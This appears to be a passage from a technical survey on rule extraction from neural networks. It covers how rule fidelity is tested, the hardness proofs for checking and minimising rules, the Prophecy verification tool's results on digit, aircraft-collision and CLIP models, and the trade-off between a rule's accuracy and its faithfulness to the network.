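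A trivial rule can also have high fidelity, since "always no" agrees 98% of the time with a network that answers "no" in 98% of cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore uses four tests for a simplified rule. The rule's probabilities must correlate with the network's, its accuracy must be similar, and it must match the network case by case more often than chance would. In the fourth test, the researchers alter the network's internals to see whether the match depends on parts that the rule doesn't mention.

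### A rule as a claim about every input

Wurm defines a rule as a condition on the network's input and a conclusion about its output. A rule is true of the network only if every input that meets the condition produces an output that meets the conclusion. By this definition, the rule above is two rules. "IF x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 THEN yes" is true, because h1 is then at least 0.5 and h2 is never negative. "IF x1 + x2 < 1.5 THEN no" is false, because the input (0, 0, 1) gives an output of 1.

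Wurm considers propositional, oblique, M-of-N and monotonicity rules. Wurm's M-of-N rules can require at least, at most or exactly M conditions to hold. A monotonicity rule compares two inputs, as in "a higher income never lowers the score".

Fuzzy rules such as "IF income is high THEN the score is high" are not simply true or false, so Wurm replaces them with monotonicity rules. This loses a good deal, since a monotonicity rule omits the membership function for "high". To check a monotonicity rule, one can feed one applicant into each of two copies of the network and treat the two copies as a single larger network. The claim that the applicant with the higher income never gets the lower score is then an oblique rule about the larger network.

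For ReLU networks, checking any of the four types is co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule one out in every case. Wurm proves the same for Boolean networks, whose units output only 0 or 1 and whose weights and biases are −1, 0 or 1.

### Why checking is hard

The proof for ReLU networks turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses, each joining three conditions by "or", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. An example with two clauses is "A or B or C" and "not A or not B or C". The construction uses the clipped function ψ, which ReLU units can compute:

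1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable.
2. For each input x, compute ψ(2x − 1) for the variable and ψ(1 − 2x) for its negation. At x = 1 these are 1 and 0, and at x = 0 they are 0 and 1. They are never both positive.
3. For each clause, add up the values of its three conditions and apply ψ.
4. Add up the clause values, subtract one less than the number of clauses, and apply ReLU. The output reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1.
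5. Ask whether this rule is true: IF every input is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1.

With A = 1, B = 0 and C = 0, both clauses in the example have the value 1 and the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. This input breaks the rule and solves the puzzle. A fractional input can break the rule only if the puzzle has a solution, because whenever such an input gives an output of 1, setting each variable to true if its ψ(2x − 1) is positive, and to false otherwise, satisfies every clause. The rule is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a program that could check all such rules quickly could also solve all such puzzles quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a program exists.

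The rule in step 5 is about as simple as a rule can be, so short rules don't avoid the problem. The difficulty comes from the number of activation patterns. Once it is known which hidden units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods quickly determine whether an input with that pattern breaks the rule. But there can be exponentially many patterns to try, which is also why exact trees grow so large. This is a worst-case result, so a particular rule about a particular network may still be easy to check.

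Wurm also considers whole rule sets, calling a set consistent if some network can obey all its rules and exhaustive if it leaves at most one possible output for each input. For every rule type except monotonicity rules, testing either property is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the problems above. Exhaustive sets are also rare. If a finite, consistent set of propositional, oblique or M-of-N rules fixes a ReLU network's numerical output everywhere, the network must compute a constant, because finitely many rules can fix only finitely many values and a continuous function can't jump between them. This limit doesn't apply to yes-or-no answers, which can jump, or to exact trees, whose leaves contain formulas.

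### Finding the shortest rules

Short rule sets are hard to find for similar reasons. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) cites a 1996 result by Golea that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and so is extracting them directly from data. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as 3SAT. *Inducing Interpretable Voting Classifiers without Trading Accuracy for Simplicity* (2011) proves that finding the smallest set of voting rules that fits a list of examples is NP-hard, even if the examples come from a simple formula without any "not".

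The network in Wurm's proof also shows that finding the shortest exact rules is no easier than checking a rule. If an output of 1 means "yes" and the puzzle has no solution, the shortest correct rule set is "always no", so a program that could find the shortest set would determine whether the puzzle has a solution. This is one reason extraction methods use greedy searches and pruning, which give fairly short rules but don't guarantee the shortest.

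### Prophecy: learning rules and then proving them

Wurm wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before. But Thrun was testing proposed rules with validity interval analysis in the 1990s, and Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, proved extracted rules with a verification program. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, turned the second method into an automated tool. It works as follows:

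1. Run a set of cases through the network and record the activations in one layer, either as on or off or as numbers.
2. Label each case with the behaviour of interest, such as the network's answer.
3. Grow a decision tree that predicts the label from the activations.
4. Turn each branch whose training cases all have the same label into a rule, and count the cases that support it.
5. Test the rules on separate cases.
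6. Take the rule with the most support for a given label and try to prove it with Marabou, a program that verifies statements about networks.

For each alternative to the rule's answer, Marabou searches for an input that meets the rule's condition but makes the network score the alternative higher than the rule's answer. If it proves that no such input exists for any alternative, the rule holds throughout the region searched.

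Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate this on a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. Their rules describe images that the network classifies correctly. In the table, precision is the share of images meeting a rule's condition that also satisfy its conclusion, and recall is the share of the digit's correctly classified images that the rule covers.

| | Rule for "5" | Rule for "2" |
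|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 10 | 32 |
| Supporting training images | 4,332 | 917 |
| Test precision (%) | 100 | 94.7 |
| Test recall (%) | 78.2 | 18.4 |
| Rival digits ruled out | all 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Time | 15 seconds | 20 minutes |

The proof for "5" is less impressive than it looks. Its layer has ten units, one per digit, so the activations are presumably the digit scores. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202 and eight of the others to be below 1,800, so only 9 could score higher than 5. The rule for "2" concerns an earlier layer and could reveal more about how the network works, but Marabou ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

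The proofs also cover only part of the input space. Every pixel and every unit in the chosen layer must stay between the lowest and highest values found among the supporting training images, and a new image can meet the rule's condition but fall outside these limits. If a proof fails, the program shrinks the region, first fixing the layer's activations to those of one image and finally fixing the image as well. That last attempt always succeeds, but it only confirms the class the network already gave that image. Readers therefore need to know the region to understand what Prophecy has proved about a rule.

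In their 2019 experiments, Gopinath and colleagues used a rule as an intermediate step in a safety proof. The network was part of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and had six hidden layers of 50 units. A rule about the fifth layer covered 109,417 of 384,221 inputs and led to the advice "clear of conflict". To prove that a range of flight situations always gets this advice, they first proved that the rule guarantees the advice, then that those situations always satisfy the rule. This took 7 minutes, against 31 for a direct proof. But the first step succeeded only after they constrained 48 units in the layer, so they proved a much narrower rule than the one from the tree.

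Rules need testing on separate cases even when they fit their training cases perfectly. The 2025 paper also extracted rules from CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, to predict whether it would classify pictures of cars and trucks correctly. The program could choose from 263,168 activations per image but had only about 350 training images, so some activations were bound to separate correctly from wrongly classified images by chance. Both published rules had 100% precision on the training images, but on the test images the rule for wrong answers had 36% precision and the rule for correct answers had 67%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 49 wrongly and 100 correctly classified images, where always predicting "correct" would also be right 67% of the time.

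### Describing the network or the world

A disagreement between a rule and the network doesn't settle whether to change the rule. Zhou considers a case that the network gets wrong, where a rule must either copy the mistake and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Rules with 100% fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network, so more accurate rules must disagree with it somewhere.

Zhou concludes that researchers have confused two aims. If they want a readable model that gives correct answers, the network is only a tool for building it, and they should ignore fidelity. If they want to understand the network, they should ignore accuracy, and rules that are more accurate than the network are even a bad sign. Zhou regards the first aim as the main one. But anyone with that aim also has to show that extraction beats learning rules directly from the data. ECLAIRE's comparisons, for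 example, did not test this.

For classifiers, high fidelity limits the conflict, because the rules' accuracy can differ from the network's by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree. Numerical predictions have no such simple limit. On medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh reports a linear formula that accounted for 92% of the variation in a network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in the actual costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in actual costs, and an ordinary linear regression on the data for 78%. The formula's 67% is suspiciously low, because if all the figures come from the same cases, most of the network's squared error must follow a linear pattern that a simple correction would have removed.

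Adding prior knowledge to extracted rules can make them more accurate but less faithful to the network, which makes it more important to choose between these aims. Suppose that, among 1,000 applicants, a bank's network wrongly approves 15 who are under 18, and the extracted rules reproduce these mistakes. If an expert adds the rule "never approve an applicant under 18", the rules' accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points and their fidelity falls by the same amount. This is an improvement if the bank replaces the network with the rules. But if the network still makes the decisions, anyone who reads the rules to find out what the network does will miss the fault.

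The bank could instead train the network with a penalty for breaking the expert's rule. Since "IF age < 18 THEN refuse" is a propositional rule, a verification program can then try to prove that the network never breaks it.

### What rule counts leave out

The number of rules and conditions shows how much there is to read, but it depends on notation. "At least 5 of 13" can be written as one rule with 13 conditions or as 1,287 rules with five conditions each. The complexity score of Odense and d'Avila Garcez avoids this ambiguity, but it makes "at least 5 of 13" look far more complicated than most readers would find it.

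The counts also don't reflect what the conditions mean. Prophecy's rule for CLIP's mistakes has only three conditions, and the first is that activation number 139,445 is at most −1.788. Few people could explain how that relates to cars or trucks. In the TREPAN Reloaded study, participants understood some trees better than others of the same size.

A more direct test would be to give people the rules and some new cases, ask them to predict the network's answers, and count how many they get right. They would do badly if the rules were confusing, or if the rules were clear but wrong about the network.
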